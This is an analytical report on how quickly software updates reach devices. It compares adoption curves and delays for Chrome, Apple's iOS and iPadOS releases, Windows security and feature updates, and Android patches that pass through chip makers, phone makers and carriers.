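Organizations often choose to keep their computers on an older browser version. Google and Microsoft both offer them a channel called Extended Stable, which gets new versions every eight weeks. Chrome's Extended Stable also gets the weekly security fixes, so computers that look far behind in a table of version shares may have the latest ones. But when Google corrects a fault only in the next full version, these computers get the correction later.

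Google now recommends the two-week channel for most company users. Administrators can set a restart deadline through the RelaunchNotification policy, which starts with a reminder and ends with a forced restart. A well-run company may therefore finish an update sooner than a household where the browser stays open for weeks.

The updater can't work on some computers. Duebendorfer and Frei suspected that some of the 3% of Chrome users who were not up to date had deleted the updater or were behind a firewall that blocked it. Others used computers in internet cafés or test laboratories that start from a fixed copy of the system. Each restart brings back the old browser until someone replaces that copy. Browser makers also stop supporting old operating systems, which changes to the updater can't fix.

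Duebendorfer and Frei also thought that a significant share of users didn't restart within three weeks. They found that 3% of the day's Chrome users were not on the latest version, so at most 3% were running old code because they hadn't restarted. This limit applies to early 2009, when Chrome was new. If the same share held for a browser with a billion daily users, 30 million would still be running the old code after three weeks.

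## Updates that wait for the user: iPhones and iPads

Chrome's updater can replace the browser's files while someone is using it, but installing a new version of iOS puts the phone out of use for several minutes and may change the look of every screen. Apple leaves more of the timing to the owner and also delays automatic updates by weeks or months. As a result, a new version takes months to reach most supported iPhones, even though all of them can download it on the first day.

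### One release day, but a delayed push

Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so it doesn't have to wait for another manufacturer to adapt a release. Free Press Journal's *Apple Event 2026* (2026) reported that iOS 27 would be available worldwide from September 14, 2026, on supported phones including every model from the iPhone 13 to the iPhone 17. According to iClarified's *iOS 27 Upgrade Bug Shows iOS 26.7 Instead* (2026), a widespread fault at launch showed people a download of iOS 26.7 after they selected the upgrade to iOS 27.

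Most owners don't go looking for an update. iPhones have been able to install updates automatically since iOS 12 in 2018, but Apple stages the rollout and deliberately delays automatic installation. In 2022, AppleInsider reported that an iPhone owner had complained to Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, that his phone had not updated itself two weeks after the release of iOS 15.4. Federighi replied that Apple first offers an update to people who look for it in Settings. Automatic installation follows "1-4 weeks later (after we've received feedback on the update)", according to the email quoted by Cult of Mac.

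That exchange was about a point release. Apple has waited longer to update phones automatically to yearly versions. Smith (2025), in *Considerations for New iOS Versions*, published data from Widgetsmith, an iPhone app. In the autumn of 2024, phones with iOS 18 made up about 60% of the app's new downloads on the launch weekend. Their share then fell to 40%, rose slowly and jumped to about 80% at the end of November, when Apple turned on broad automatic updates about ten weeks after the release. New downloads of one app are a biased sample, but the bias is unlikely to have changed suddenly in late November.

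Apple also decides which update the Settings app displays most prominently. MacRumors' *Apple Pushes iPhone Users Still on iOS 18 to Upgrade to iOS 26* (2025) reports that until December 2, 2025, 78 days after iOS 26 was released, the app gave iOS 18 updates the main position and showed iOS 26 as an optional upgrade at the bottom of the screen. Apple moved iOS 27 to the main position much sooner, on October 8, 2026, 24 days after its release, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Pushing iPhone Users Still on iOS 26 to Install iOS 27* (2026).

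Even then, the phone needs Wi-Fi, enough charge, free storage and a restart. Automatic installation usually happens at night, while the phone is charging. Companies that force updates on employees' phones face the same limits. The security company Sophos warns in its documentation page *Enforced Background Security Improvement* that a forced system update can fail if the battery or storage is too low. Someone who charges the phone only in the car, or whose storage is full of videos, could miss the automatic update every night.

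### What Apple's counts show

Apple updates its adoption figures about twice a year, usually in winter and June. The table combines counts from two MacRumors articles, *How Popular is iOS 26?* (2026) and *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). "Recent" devices are those Apple introduced in the four years before the count.

| Version | Date of count | Days since release | All iPhones | Recent iPhones | All iPads | Recent iPads |
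|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | January 21, 2025 | 127 | 68% | 76% | 53% | 63% |
| 18 | June 5, 2025 | 262 | 82% | 88% | 71% | 81% |
| 26 | February 12, 2026 | 150 | 66% | 74% | 57% | 66% |
| 26 | June 7, 2026 | 265 | 79% | 86% | 68% | 79% |

These counts start too late to give a half-time for iPhones, because more than half already had the new version by the first count. For iPads, the half-time of version 18 must have been shortly before day 127. iPad adoption rose by 0.13 percentage points a day between January and June 2025, and if it rose at least that fast before January, it passed 50% no earlier than about day 104.

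Neither version reached 90% of iPhones before Apple announced the next one in June. Later figures still narrow down when iOS 18 reached 90%, if phones on iOS 26 are counted too. According to Miller, 66% of all iPhones ran iOS 26 in February 2026 and another 24% ran iOS 18, so 90% ran iOS 18 or later 514 days after iOS 18's release. In June 2025, on day 262, the share was 82%. iOS 18 therefore took between about nine and seventeen months to reach 90%, longer than even the slow estimate of 246 days for Chrome by Nappa and colleagues. Part of the rise came from people replacing old phones rather than updating them.

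iPads are slower still. Mendes (2026), in *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18*, listed 68% of iPads on version 26 and 17% on version 18 in June 2026. So 15% of iPads still ran something older than version 18 almost 21 months after its release, compared with 7% of iPhones.

Across the four counts, iPads trailed iPhones by 9 to 15 percentage points. Device age explains only part of the gap, since recent iPads also trailed recent iPhones by 7 to 13 points. A more likely reason is that many iPads spend days unused or uncharged, though Apple's figures don't show how often people use each device.

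Recent iPhones were 6 to 8 points ahead of all iPhones. Their lead over older iPhones was larger, because the total includes the recent ones. Apple doesn't give the size of the two groups. If half of the iPhones counted in June 2026 were recent, about 72% of the older ones had iOS 26. If three quarters were recent, only 58% did.

It is also unclear why the older phones lag. Mendes describes the larger group as the iPhones in use that can run iOS 26, while MacRumors describes it as all iPhones. If MacRumors is right, some of the phones without iOS 26 can't install it. If Mendes is right, they all can, and the lag comes from full storage, worn batteries or owners who don't want to update an old phone.

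### The half-time of iOS 27

By early December 2026, Apple had not published a count for iOS 27, so the best figures come from TelemetryDeck, which counts iPhones and iPads together. Its sample differs too much from Apple's to combine their figures in a single curve. In the last week of August, two weeks before the release, about 3% of the devices in its sample ran iOS 27, presumably as test versions.

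| Time of count in 2026 | Days since release | Share on iOS 27 |
|---|---|---|
| End of September | about 16 | 16% |
| End of October | about 47 | 36.4% |
| Between November 30 and December 3 | 77–80 | 60.7% |

The last row has a range because Vaculík loaded the data on December 3, but the figure probably describes the end of November, since TelemetryDeck updates its charts monthly. A straight line between the last two counts crosses 50% on day 64 if the last count was on day 77, and on day 66 if it was on day 80, so the half-time is about nine weeks. The true curve may bend between the two counts, but it must cross 50% somewhere between them.

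TelemetryDeck's monthly schedule makes its figures easy to misdate. *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* (Vaculík, 2026) put the share of iOS 27 at 16.3%, using data loaded on October 30, but that figure matches TelemetryDeck's value for the end of September. Dating it to the end of October would lengthen the half-time to about ten weeks.

TelemetryDeck's own figures are also inconsistent. Its *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) put iOS 27.0 at 31.9% and iOS 27.2 at 8.4% at the end of October, which add up to 40.3% rather than 36.4%. Using the higher figure shortens the half-time only slightly, to between 61 and 63 days.

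The share of waiting devices that moved to iOS 27 each day rose from about 0.9% in October to about 1.5% in November. This rate should fall over time when some users are more eager to update than others, because the eager ones update first. The increase suggests that something other than the users changed, and an obvious possible cause is Apple's decision to give iOS 27 the main position in October. If the October total was 40.3%, the increase was smaller, from about 1.1% to 1.3%.

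### Why adoption starts more slowly than it used to

iPhone owners once updated far faster. Mixpanel, a company that collects usage data from apps, found iOS 7 on 29% of Apple's mobile devices within 16 hours of its release in 2013, according to Fortune's *iOS 7 adoption rate* (2013). After 27 days the share was 71%, as Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *Mixpanel*, reported, while iOS 6 had needed 30 days to reach 61%. By 2017, iOS 11 took ten days to reach the 29% that iOS 7 had reached overnight. A year later, iOS 12 was on only 21% after ten days, according to Statista's *iOS update adoption* (2018), which also used Mixpanel's data.

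Apple's current policies can't have caused that part of the slowdown because it came before them. Automatic updates arrived with iOS 12, and the option to stay on the previous version arrived with iOS 15. The typical owner may have changed instead, since Mixpanel's data suggested that only about 350 million Apple mobile devices were active in 2013, and people who bought their first iPhone later may have cared less about new software. The mix of apps that used Mixpanel could also have changed, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

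For recent versions, Apple's pacing is the best-supported explanation. Adoption in Smith's data jumped when Apple turned on automatic updates, and the comparison between iOS 26 and iOS 27 also fits. In TelemetryDeck's data, iOS 27 passed 55% around day 71. iOS 26 was at 54.8% in the January count that Cult of Mac reported, on days 126 to 132, or on day 107 if the figure describes the end of December. iOS 26 therefore took five to nine weeks longer to reach about the same share, and Apple gave it the main position in Settings almost eight weeks later in its rollout than iOS 27.

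Pacing explains less of the difference between iOS 26 and iOS 18. Apple began to push each around the end of November, with only a few days' difference between the two years. Yet according to Pixel Envy, iOS 26's share among Wikimedia's visitors in mid-January was about 20 points below iOS 18's a year earlier, too large a gap for those few days to explain. Apple may have increased automatic installations more slowly after December 2. TelemetryDeck noted that Apple seemed to push new versions more aggressively in 2026, starting with iOS 26.2, which peaked at over 67% in February.

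The other common explanation is that people disliked the Liquid Glass redesign, but a big redesign doesn't always slow adoption. According to 快科技's *iOS 27发布 苹果晒iOS 26升级率* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Liquid Glass was Apple's largest redesign since iOS 7, which spread at record speed. iPads also got the new design, and adoption on them did not clearly fall. Subtracting 23 days of growth from the February count gives about 55% of all iPads on version 26 at day 127, against 53% for version 18. The true figure for version 26 may have been a little lower, because adoption probably grew faster before February, but the two versions were roughly level.

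By June, the adoption gap with iOS 18 was only three points among all iPhones and two among recent ones, which suggests that few owners had refused the redesign for good. Dislike may still have delayed people who eventually gave in. One reader commenting on MacRumors' June report described daily prompts to leave iOS 18, even with automatic updates off, and said their parents had updated by accident. The high share in June is therefore weak evidence that people had come to like the design.

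iOS 27 can't settle the question, because Apple changed two things at once. It pushed the new version earlier and also added a slider that makes Liquid Glass more or less transparent. Most of the people who could move to iOS 27 had already accepted the redesign when they installed iOS 26.

Apple continues to fix security bugs in the older version, which gives cautious owners a reason to wait. MacRumors' *iOS 27 and iOS 26.7 Fix More Than 100 Security Bugs* (2026) counted over 100 fixes in iOS 27 and over 80 in iOS 26.7, which Apple released on the same day. The two shared 75 fixes, so owners who stayed on iOS 26 could get most of the protection. But owners of iOS 18 phones had the same kind of choice in earlier years, so this doesn't explain why iOS 26 had weaker uptake than iOS 18.

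Few people who stayed on iOS 26 seem to have installed the September fixes. At the end of October, TelemetryDeck found iOS 26 on 55.0% of devices. iOS 26.6 was on 36.3% of all devices and iOS 26.5 on 11.6%, which leaves at most about 7% for iOS 26.7 and every other version of iOS 26. So at most about one in eight of the devices still on iOS 26 had the fixes. Most of the owners of iOS 26 devices had apparently just not updated for at least six weeks, rather than choosing the older system for its security updates.

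### Point releases

Apple would normally ship an urgent fix in a point release, which it can issue at any time of year. Point releases spread much faster than yearly versions. The table gives TelemetryDeck's 2026 figures, again for iPhones and iPads together.

| Release | Release date | Time of count | Days since release | Share on this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.5 | May 11 | End of May | about 20 | over 47% |
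| iOS 26.5 | May 11 | Late July | about 75 | just under 80% |
| iOS 26.6 | July 27 | Beginning of September | about 40 | over 60% |
| iOS 27.2 | October 26 | End of October | about 5 | 8.4% |

The half-time of iOS 26.5 was about three weeks, a third as long as that of iOS 27. Nearly half of all devices had it by day 20, which fits Federighi's figure of one to four weeks before automatic installation. Its share peaked at just under 80% because iOS 26.6 then replaced it and some devices were not on iOS 26 at all. At most about 91% of devices were on iOS 26 or later that summer, so iOS 26.5 had reached nearly nine tenths of those.

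Its successor, iOS 26.6, had less time to spread because iOS 27 followed seven weeks later. MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6 With iOS 27 Optimizations* (2026) confirms the July release date and describes the update as partly a preparation for iOS 27. Other versions peaked at similar levels, with iOS 26.3 at over 64% in March and iOS 26.4 at over 55% in early May. As with Chrome, these peaks depend largely on the time until the next release.

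No comparable figures exist for iOS 27.1, because Apple offered it only for its newest iPhone (Hardy, 2026, *iOS 27.1 is here, but you probably can't install it*). For most owners, iOS 27.2 was the first larger point release of iOS 27.

A fix can spread much more slowly if Apple releases it alongside a new yearly version. On September 14, Apple released the same 75 fixes in both iOS 27 and iOS 26.7. By the end of October, about 36% of TelemetryDeck's devices had iOS 27 and at most 7% had iOS 26.7. The fixes had therefore reached no more than about 44% of devices after nearly seven weeks, except for any fixes that Apple also included in updates for older systems. iOS 26.5 had reached a larger share in less than half that time.

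This is probably because owners had two updates to choose from, and Apple was holding back automatic installation of the larger one. Anyone who opened Settings before October 8 saw iOS 26.7 as the main update, but people who rely on automatic updates rarely open that screen. An urgent fix would probably spread faster in a separate point release than in the first version of a new operating system.

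### Background security updates

Apple has a faster method for small fixes, which it calls Background Security Improvements. These replace only certain parts of the system, such as Safari, its WebKit engine and some shared libraries. Apple keeps those parts in sealed disk images, separate from the rest of the system, and can patch the images without rebuilding the whole system. When the method was still called Rapid Security Responses, Apple wrote that such an update needs much less battery charge than a full one.

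Devices install these updates automatically by default. An iPhone still has to restart, but on a Mac, relaunching Safari can be enough for some fixes. Apple first used the renamed system publicly on March 17, 2026, to fix a WebKit flaw, according to Apple's *About the security content of Background Security Improvements for iOS 26.3.1* (2026). The flaw could let a malicious web page bypass the rule that stops one site from reading another's data.

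The method's main limit is that it works only on the latest version of the system. TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026) pointed out that the March update required iOS 26.3.1, which Apple had released mainly to support its Studio Display monitors, so probably few people had it. In TelemetryDeck's data, the share of devices on any version of iOS 26.3 peaked at a little over 64% in March. Even if all those devices had been on iOS 26.3.1, more than a third of devices would have needed a full system update to get the fix.

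Company policies can have the same effect. Administrators who delay system updates don't directly delay these small ones, according to Apple's *Background Security Improvements support*. But a phone still waiting for the latest point release can't install a small update made for that release.

Neither Apple's adoption figures nor TelemetryDeck's charts separate devices with the March fix from others on the same version, so its half-time is unknown. The only evidence on its speed is anecdotal and comes from TidBITS readers who had left automatic installation on. One found the fix on an iPhone after two nights, while another's iPad took almost a week to install it. A third reported that an iPad still had not installed it after 53 hours, despite plenty of idle time on a charger. These delays may not be typical, since people whose updates fail are more likely to comment, but they show that automatic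 installation can take days even for a small security fix.

Small updates are also easier to undo than a full version of iOS. Each one comes with a second patch that reverses it, so a device can return to the last full update without downloading the old system. The owner can do this in Settings, which removes all the small updates installed since the last full one. Apple can remove the latest small update remotely through the automatic update system. The device must restart in either case.

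Apple had to withdraw an update of this kind in July 2023. The update added a letter to Safari's version number, which stopped some websites, including Facebook and Instagram, from recognizing the browser. Apple issued a corrected update within days. It then released no more updates of this kind for the next two yearly versions of its systems, according to TidBITS, which suspects that the mistake deterred Apple.

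## Staged and deferred updates: Windows

iPhone owners can put off Apple's yearly versions and its small security releases alike. Windows separates the two more sharply. On most home computers, the monthly security update downloads and installs itself, and the owner decides little more than when to restart. The yearly feature update, which moves Windows 11 from one numbered version to the next, goes first to people who ask for it and reaches other computers over several months. Companies can delay both.

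Microsoft names each version after the half-year of its release, so 24H2 came out in the second half of 2024. Its successors on existing computers are 25H2 and 26H2.

### The monthly security update

Microsoft releases security fixes on the second Tuesday of every month. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 25H2 update history* explains that each update includes all the earlier fixes. A laptop that has been off for several months therefore needs only the latest one.

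A single update also covers several versions of Windows. *KB5127648 Windows 11 Cumulative Update* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notes for October 13, 2026, lists the resulting build numbers as 26100.9711 on 24H2, 26200.9711 on 25H2 and 26300.9711 on 26H2. The part before the dot identifies the version, and the part after it the monthly update. Two computers whose numbers both end in 9711 have the same month's fixes, even if one is two versions behind. So as long as Microsoft supports the older versions, the share of computers on the newest one is a very poor measure of how far a security fix has spread.

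Automatic installation can fail even when the owner does nothing to stop it. On some computers, the May 12, 2026 update stopped a little over a third of the way through, according to Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 25H2 known issues and notifications*. These computers had too little free space, sometimes less than 10 MB, on a small part of the disk that Windows uses to start up. Windows undid the changes, which left the computers without that month's fixes. Microsoft worked around the fault remotely within a week. *Known and Resolved issues for Windows 11 version 25H2*, a copy of Microsoft's status list, dates the lasting fix to May 29.

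### Who gets the yearly update, and when

Microsoft released Windows 11 26H2 on September 29, 2026. At first it offered the new version only to people who had turned on the setting "Get the latest updates as soon as they're available", and it expected the rollout to expand over the next few months. But by October 21, 22 days after the release, anyone with an eligible computer on 24H2 or 25H2 could get the new version by checking for updates (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft makes Windows 11 26H2 available to more PCs*).

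Most people don't check, however, and automatic installation can come much later. Microsoft released 25H2 on September 30, 2025. Early in 2026, it began installing the update automatically on computers that ran the Home or Pro edition of 24H2 and weren't managed by an IT department. By March 27, 2026, 178 days after the release, the automatic rollout covered all of these computers. Even then, each computer received the update only after Microsoft's system classified that computer as ready.

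Microsoft uses machine learning to decide when a device is ready for the update. It tells owners they will receive the update when "data shows your device is ready", but its status and history pages for 25H2 don't list the data or explain how the system weighs them.

If a driver or program is known to conflict with a new version of Windows, Microsoft can place a safeguard hold, which stops Windows Update from offering that version to the affected computers until a fix is ready. Microsoft lists these holds on the status page for each version. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 25H2 known issues causing upgrade nightmare* warned that such issues could block or delay the upgrade, although none was still blocking it when the site last revised its list. In the formula for adoption curves, computers under a hold are a group with their own delay d, which ends when Microsoft lifts the hold.

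Microsoft pushes updates hardest when a version is about to lose support. The Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 24H2 stopped receiving monthly updates after October 13, 2026, according to Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* (2026). Two hundred days before that date, the automatic rollout of 25H2 already covered every unmanaged computer running those editions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft to force updates to Windows 11 25H2 for PCs* called this force-updating, but according to Microsoft's own page, owners can choose when to restart and can postpone the update. The page mentions no way to refuse it permanently.

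### One small package and one separate version

A feature update used to replace most of the operating system. Moving from 24H2 to 25H2 takes only a small download and one restart, because the two versions share the same underlying code. Microsoft adds new features through the monthly updates during the year but leaves some switched off. A small file called an enablement package then turns them on and changes the version number. *Windows 11 version 26H2 now generally available*, a copy of Microsoft's announcement, describes the same method for moving from 24H2 or 25H2 to 26H2.

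The enablement package contains almost none of the new version's code, so it works only on a computer that already has that code. According to Microsoft's *Feature update to Windows 11, version 25H2 by using an enablement package*, the computer must run 24H2 and have a prerequisite update installed. A computer on an older version, such as 23H2, needs a full upgrade.

This method removes much of the download and installation time from the yearly update, but users must still wait for Microsoft to offer it. It also affects how a maker could withdraw a faulty feature, because returning a computer from 25H2 to 24H2 would leave the shared code on the disk. If the fault is in that code, it might remain active.

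Version 26H1 is outside this sequence. Microsoft made it for new types of processor, and manufacturers install it on selected new computers before selling them. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 26H1 coming to select new devices in early 2026* (2026) says that Windows Update won't offer it to existing machines. Notebookcheck explains that 26H1 has the same features as 25H2 but a different core, so the small package for 26H2 doesn't work on it. Microsoft's *Get ready for Windows 11, version 26H2* (2026) says that 26H1 computers cannot move to 26H2.

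An analyst has to treat these computers separately because they were sold with 26H1, so their number does not measure how quickly owners install updates. Including them when calculating the share on 26H2 also lowers the maximum share that 26H2 can reach, even though their owners have not refused an update.

### Windows Update in 2006

One of the few direct measurements of how quickly Windows computers took a security update is now twenty years old. *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) used Microsoft server logs covering about 300 million computers, collected at various times over more than a year. The most useful set recorded about 300 million update checks a day across all of Microsoft's update servers from January 4 to 6, 2006. Microsoft released a security patch on January 5.

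Computers checked for updates at random intervals of 18 to 22 hours. If a computer was off when a check was due, it checked five to ten minutes after it next started. A computer that was always on would have found a new patch after about 10 hours on average and after 22 hours at most. But only about 20% of computers were always on. For the rest, the timing of checks also depended on when their owners started them, and the number of checks rose and fell with the time of day on each continent.

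The logs contained about 150 million internet addresses over the three days, and 117 million of them, or 78%, appeared on the first day. These addresses had contacted the server but had not necessarily installed the patch. To measure installation, Gkantsidis and colleagues tracked the share of users who still needed a patch. Before the release, that share was mostly below 10%. After the release, the share who needed the new patch fell below 20% by the end of the same day, so more than 80% had apparently installed it within 24 hours.

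That is faster than any of the Chrome or iPhone figures, but the count is biased toward fast updates. It includes only computers that contacted Microsoft during those three days, which leaves out any that were switched off all week or had automatic updates turned off. Internet addresses are also a poor measure of the number of computers, since as many as 240,000 shared a single address. The patches were far smaller than today's cumulative updates, which take longer to install. One from June 2005 required a download of 22 to 800 kilobytes, depending on how old the computer's files were.

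The study also gives some idea of how much automatic updating helped. In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP that turned automatic updates on by default. Of the computers that downloaded it, fewer than 5% had the most recent patches, and 60% still had the original 2001 version of the system. By January 2006, more than 90% of the computers contacting Microsoft were fully patched. The comparison is crude because the 2004 data came from one download server and from people who fetched the service pack by hand, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

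Even with automatic updates, users in some countries were more up to date than in others. When the June 2005 patch came out, about 90% of the users who downloaded it in the United States and Japan already had the previous version, compared with 50% to 70% in China and France. Gkantsidis and colleagues suggested that download speeds and time spent online explained the difference.

### The hours a computer spends online

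Microsoft later measured the effect of time online on updates directly, and Guyer's minimum of two continuous hours of connection and six hours in total comes from that measurement. The two continuous hours can be part of the six, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Says Windows May Need up to 8 Hours to Update* seems to have added the two numbers.

Guyer's post also reports that about half of the Windows 10 computers on a version Microsoft no longer serviced fell short of this minimum, as did about a quarter of those on a serviced version whose security updates were more than 60 days out of date.

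The second figure is more relevant to an urgent fix. Three quarters of these computers were online for long enough and still didn't update, so a lack of time online doesn't explain most of the delay. Full disks, failed installations, paused updates and company policies could all have contributed. Guyer doesn't say how many up-to-date computers were also online for too little time, so some of the remaining quarter may have failed to update for a different reason.

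The threshold is a rule of thumb. In the forum thread *Connectivity data for Update compliance* (2022), Guyer explained that the time a monthly update needs depends on the computer's connection speed, its other resources and how far behind on updates it is. A computer that is rarely online may therefore need more time for each update than one that is up to date.

Guyer advises administrators to change power settings that put computers into a deep sleep too soon. He also suggests excluding computers with too little connected time from the success figures. Excluding them helps administrators find fixable faults, but it inflates reported adoption, as excluding inactive devices does.

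### No public curve for 24H2 or 25H2

Microsoft's servers handle the updates for most Windows computers, so the company could presumably plot an adoption curve for every version. But it doesn't publish the share of Windows 11 computers on 24H2 or 25H2, or the share that have installed a given month's security update. Microsoft does announce how widely it offers a version, which indicates the earliest date computers could have adopted it but not how long half of them took to do so.

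Web traffic counts are a weak substitute because the user agent string is the same for Windows 10 and Windows 11, so it can't separate 24H2 from 25H2. Statcounter does publish a share for Windows 11 as a whole, but Windows Central's *Windows 11 has seemingly burst through the wall* (2026) noted that this share fell for two months in a row, to below its July 2025 level, and then rose sharply. Few people go back from Windows 11 to Windows 10, so the fall probably came from a change in what Statcounter counted. Windows Central advises readers to look at the trend rather than exact percentages.

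Company inventories give a better count of Windows 11, though only for workplaces. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) uses data from Lansweeper, whose software lists the devices on its customers' networks. In July 2026, 78.8% of the Windows devices ran Windows 11 and 16.9% ran Windows 10, which had lost its regular support nine months earlier. The published figures don't divide Windows 11 by version.

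Lansweeper found that 18.7% of the devices ran an unsupported system and that the share would reach 40.9% within six months. This rise of 22 percentage points is more likely to come from the many devices running a version of Windows 11 that was about to lose support than from the end of Microsoft's extended updates for Windows 10, as Libeer suggests. The extended updates end in October 2027, well outside the six months, and most Windows 10 devices should already be in the 18.7%. Support for the Pro edition of Windows 11 24H2 ended in October 2026, and *Windows 11 25H2* (Helm, 2025) gives November 2026 for the Enterprise edition of 23H2.

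If all 22 points were Windows 11, about 28% of the Windows 11 devices in these companies were on such a version less than three months before 24H2 Pro lost support. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because support for a long-term edition of Windows 10 also ended in October. The 22 points exclude Enterprise computers on 24H2, which have support until October 2027, so this estimate doesn't give the share on 25H2.

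### How companies defer updates

Companies have more reason than households to delay updates, because a bad update can stop work across a whole company at once. According to *Known and Resolved issues for Windows 11 version 25H2*, the update of September 8, 2026 made Remote Desktop, which employees use to work on a distant computer, unstable on some machines. Microsoft released a fix on September 14. The September 8 update could also break the trust between a computer and its company's network, which stopped some accounts from signing in. An update dated September 22 fixed that problem. A company that waited a week could have installed the Remote Desktop fix along with the original update. To avoid both faults, it would have had to wait two weeks, during which its computers lacked the September security fixes.

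Windows has long let administrators defer monthly updates by up to 30 days and feature updates by up to 365. Many companies divide their computers into groups called deployment rings. A small ring of test machines gets the update first, a larger ring follows some days later, and the rest get it if nothing goes wrong. Each ring usually has a deadline, after which its computers install the update and restart whether or not employees agree. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 25H2 is now available* says its Autopatch service, which manages updates for companies, sends out feature updates through the same rings.

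Microsoft doesn't use rings for its own monthly updates. In an account of its internal patching, it says that it tests each update in advance and then deploys it to all its devices at once. More than 750,000 devices, including phones, connect to its network. Microsoft said elsewhere that its goal was for 95% of devices to comply within 30 days of a security update, which gives a sense of what a well-equipped company considers fast. It has a stricter rule for employees' iPhones, forcing the installation after 12 days and cutting the phone off from the network after 14.

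Restarts also delay updates on company computers. Autopatch offers hotpatching, which applies security fixes while Windows is running. Computers that use it still get fixes every month but need to restart only once every three months, so most monthly fixes take effect without one.

Delays to feature updates last months or years. The Enterprise and Education editions of each version get 36 months of support, compared with 24 for Home and Pro, so an organization can skip a version or two without losing security fixes. In *Windows 11 25H2 Upgrade Available Now*, the University of Michigan told people with 23H2 computers that they would be prompted to upgrade by June 30, 2026, nine months after the release of 25H2. Those computers would skip 24H2 and never appear in a count of its installations.

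### Two curves instead of one

Home computers start updating on the day of release, and the pace slows as only the rarely used machines remain. Workplace computers wait for their ring's turn, so they update in steps, and deadlines make most of the late ones update. The example below uses invented numbers to apply the formula for adoption curves to a monthly security update. Among home computers, 90% update automatically after an average of 5 days, 5% take an average of 60 days because they are seldom online, and 5% never update. At work, 10% of computers are offered the update at once, 30% after 7 days and 57% after 14. Computers in each ring then take an average of 2 days to install it. The remaining 3% never update.

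| Days since release | Homes, % updated | Workplaces, % updated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.9 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 68.4 | 9.7 |
| 14 | 85.6 | 39.1 |
| 21 | 90.1 | 95.3 |
| 30 | 91.7 | 97.0 |

The half-time is about 4 days for homes and 14 for workplaces, but workplaces reach 90% first, on day 18, compared with day 21 for homes. Real companies vary widely, and one without deadlines could easily start more slowly than homes and level off at a lower share of devices. For a yearly feature update, the workplace curve would shift by months.

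A combined figure can hide the difference between home and workplace computers. If half of the computers in the example are at work, 39% of the total have the update on day 7, which is far below the home share and four times the workplace share. Lansweeper's inventories follow only the workplace curve, so using them to estimate how soon home computers get a fix would probably give much too low a share for the first two weeks.

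## Fragmentation: Android across manufacturers

Microsoft can send the same Windows update to laptops from many manufacturers, but Google can't do this for most Android phones. Google publishes Android's code, and Samsung, Xiaomi and other manufacturers each build their own systems from it. A phone installs only what its manufacturer has built for that model, so most of Google's fixes reach it only after the manufacturer has adapted, tested and released them. This is the main cause of fragmentation, the spread of one operating system across many versions and manufacturers, each with its own update schedule.

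### One fix on its way to a phone

Android runs on a version of Linux, the open-source kernel that manages a computer's memory and hardware. When Linux developers fix a flaw, the fix is public immediately. The developers copy it into the long-term versions of Linux, and Google merges those into the kernel branches it maintains for Android. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) found that fixes took a median of 21.5 days to get from Linux to Google's branches, based on 201 pairs of a flaw and a branch where the fix had arrived. Including the pairs still waiting for a fix raises the median to at least 71.4 days.

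Other flaws come from the chipset, the set of processors that handles a phone's apps, graphics and wireless connections. Four companies, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Unisoc, have 99% of the market, and they write the drivers and firmware for their own chips. Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy (2024), in *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou*, measured how long Samsung and Qualcomm took to supply a patch after an outside researcher reported a flaw. Within 90 days, the usual deadline before researchers publish, Samsung had patched 46.9% of the flaws and Qualcomm 19.9%. Samsung took 185 days to patch 95% of them, and Qualcomm 348. Neither company patched severe flaws noticeably sooner.

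Chip makers have to test a patch for hundreds of phone models, and a change to the radio software may need new certification. They also have little to gain from the work. *TREBLE* (Yim, Malchev and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google engineers, rated chip makers' desire to launch new devices as high and their desire to update existing ones as low.

Google has listed Android security fixes in a monthly bulletin since August 2015. A phone's settings show its security patch level, a date that indicates which bulletin the phone is up to date with. Each bulletin has two dates. The one ending in 01 covers Android's own components, while the one ending in 05 also covers chips and other device-specific parts. Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the first date and Google the second. Two phones that both show October can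 therefore have different fixes. The bulletins also omit many chipset flaws. According to Klischies and colleagues, they included 59% of those flaws in 2021 but only 25% in 2023.

The phone maker then works out which of its models need the fix, merges it into its own code and tests the result. Samsung has sold about 1,400 model variants in 97 countries through 109 network operators. Acar and colleagues estimated that Samsung has to prepare roughly 20,000 variations of every security update.

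A new yearly version of Android takes more work, because the manufacturer has to carry its own changes over to code that Google has also changed. Mahmoudi and Nadi (2018) studied this in *The Android Update Problem* using LineageOS, a version of Android built by volunteers, because phone makers keep their code private. Google's next version had also changed 83% of the subsystems that LineageOS had changed, but only about 16% of LineageOS's changes were to the body of a function that Google had also rewritten. They judged that software could safely merge 56% of the changes, that a developer would have to decide in 28% of cases, and that the rest depended on the details.

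Some updates also need a network operator's approval. In *Deploying Android Security Updates*, Jones, Yen and colleagues (2020) collected the update announcements of the four largest American operators from 2015 to 2019, covering 274 models. The median time from Google's bulletin to the update's release was 24 days overall, 19 at T-Mobile and 29.5 at AT&T. For Motorola models that all four operators sold, the median was 10 days at T-Mobile and 37 at AT&T.

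Acar and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Samsung phones on a monthly schedule waited 29 days if they carried an operator's brand and 26 if they didn't. The two results are compatible, because an average over many operators hides the differences between fast and slow ones. Jones and colleagues even found that Samsung phones tied to an operator got updates four days earlier on average than the unlocked versions. But when Acar and colleagues wrote, four versions of the Galaxy Z Fold3 for American networks had received no updates for almost ten months, although Samsung listed the phone for monthly updates.

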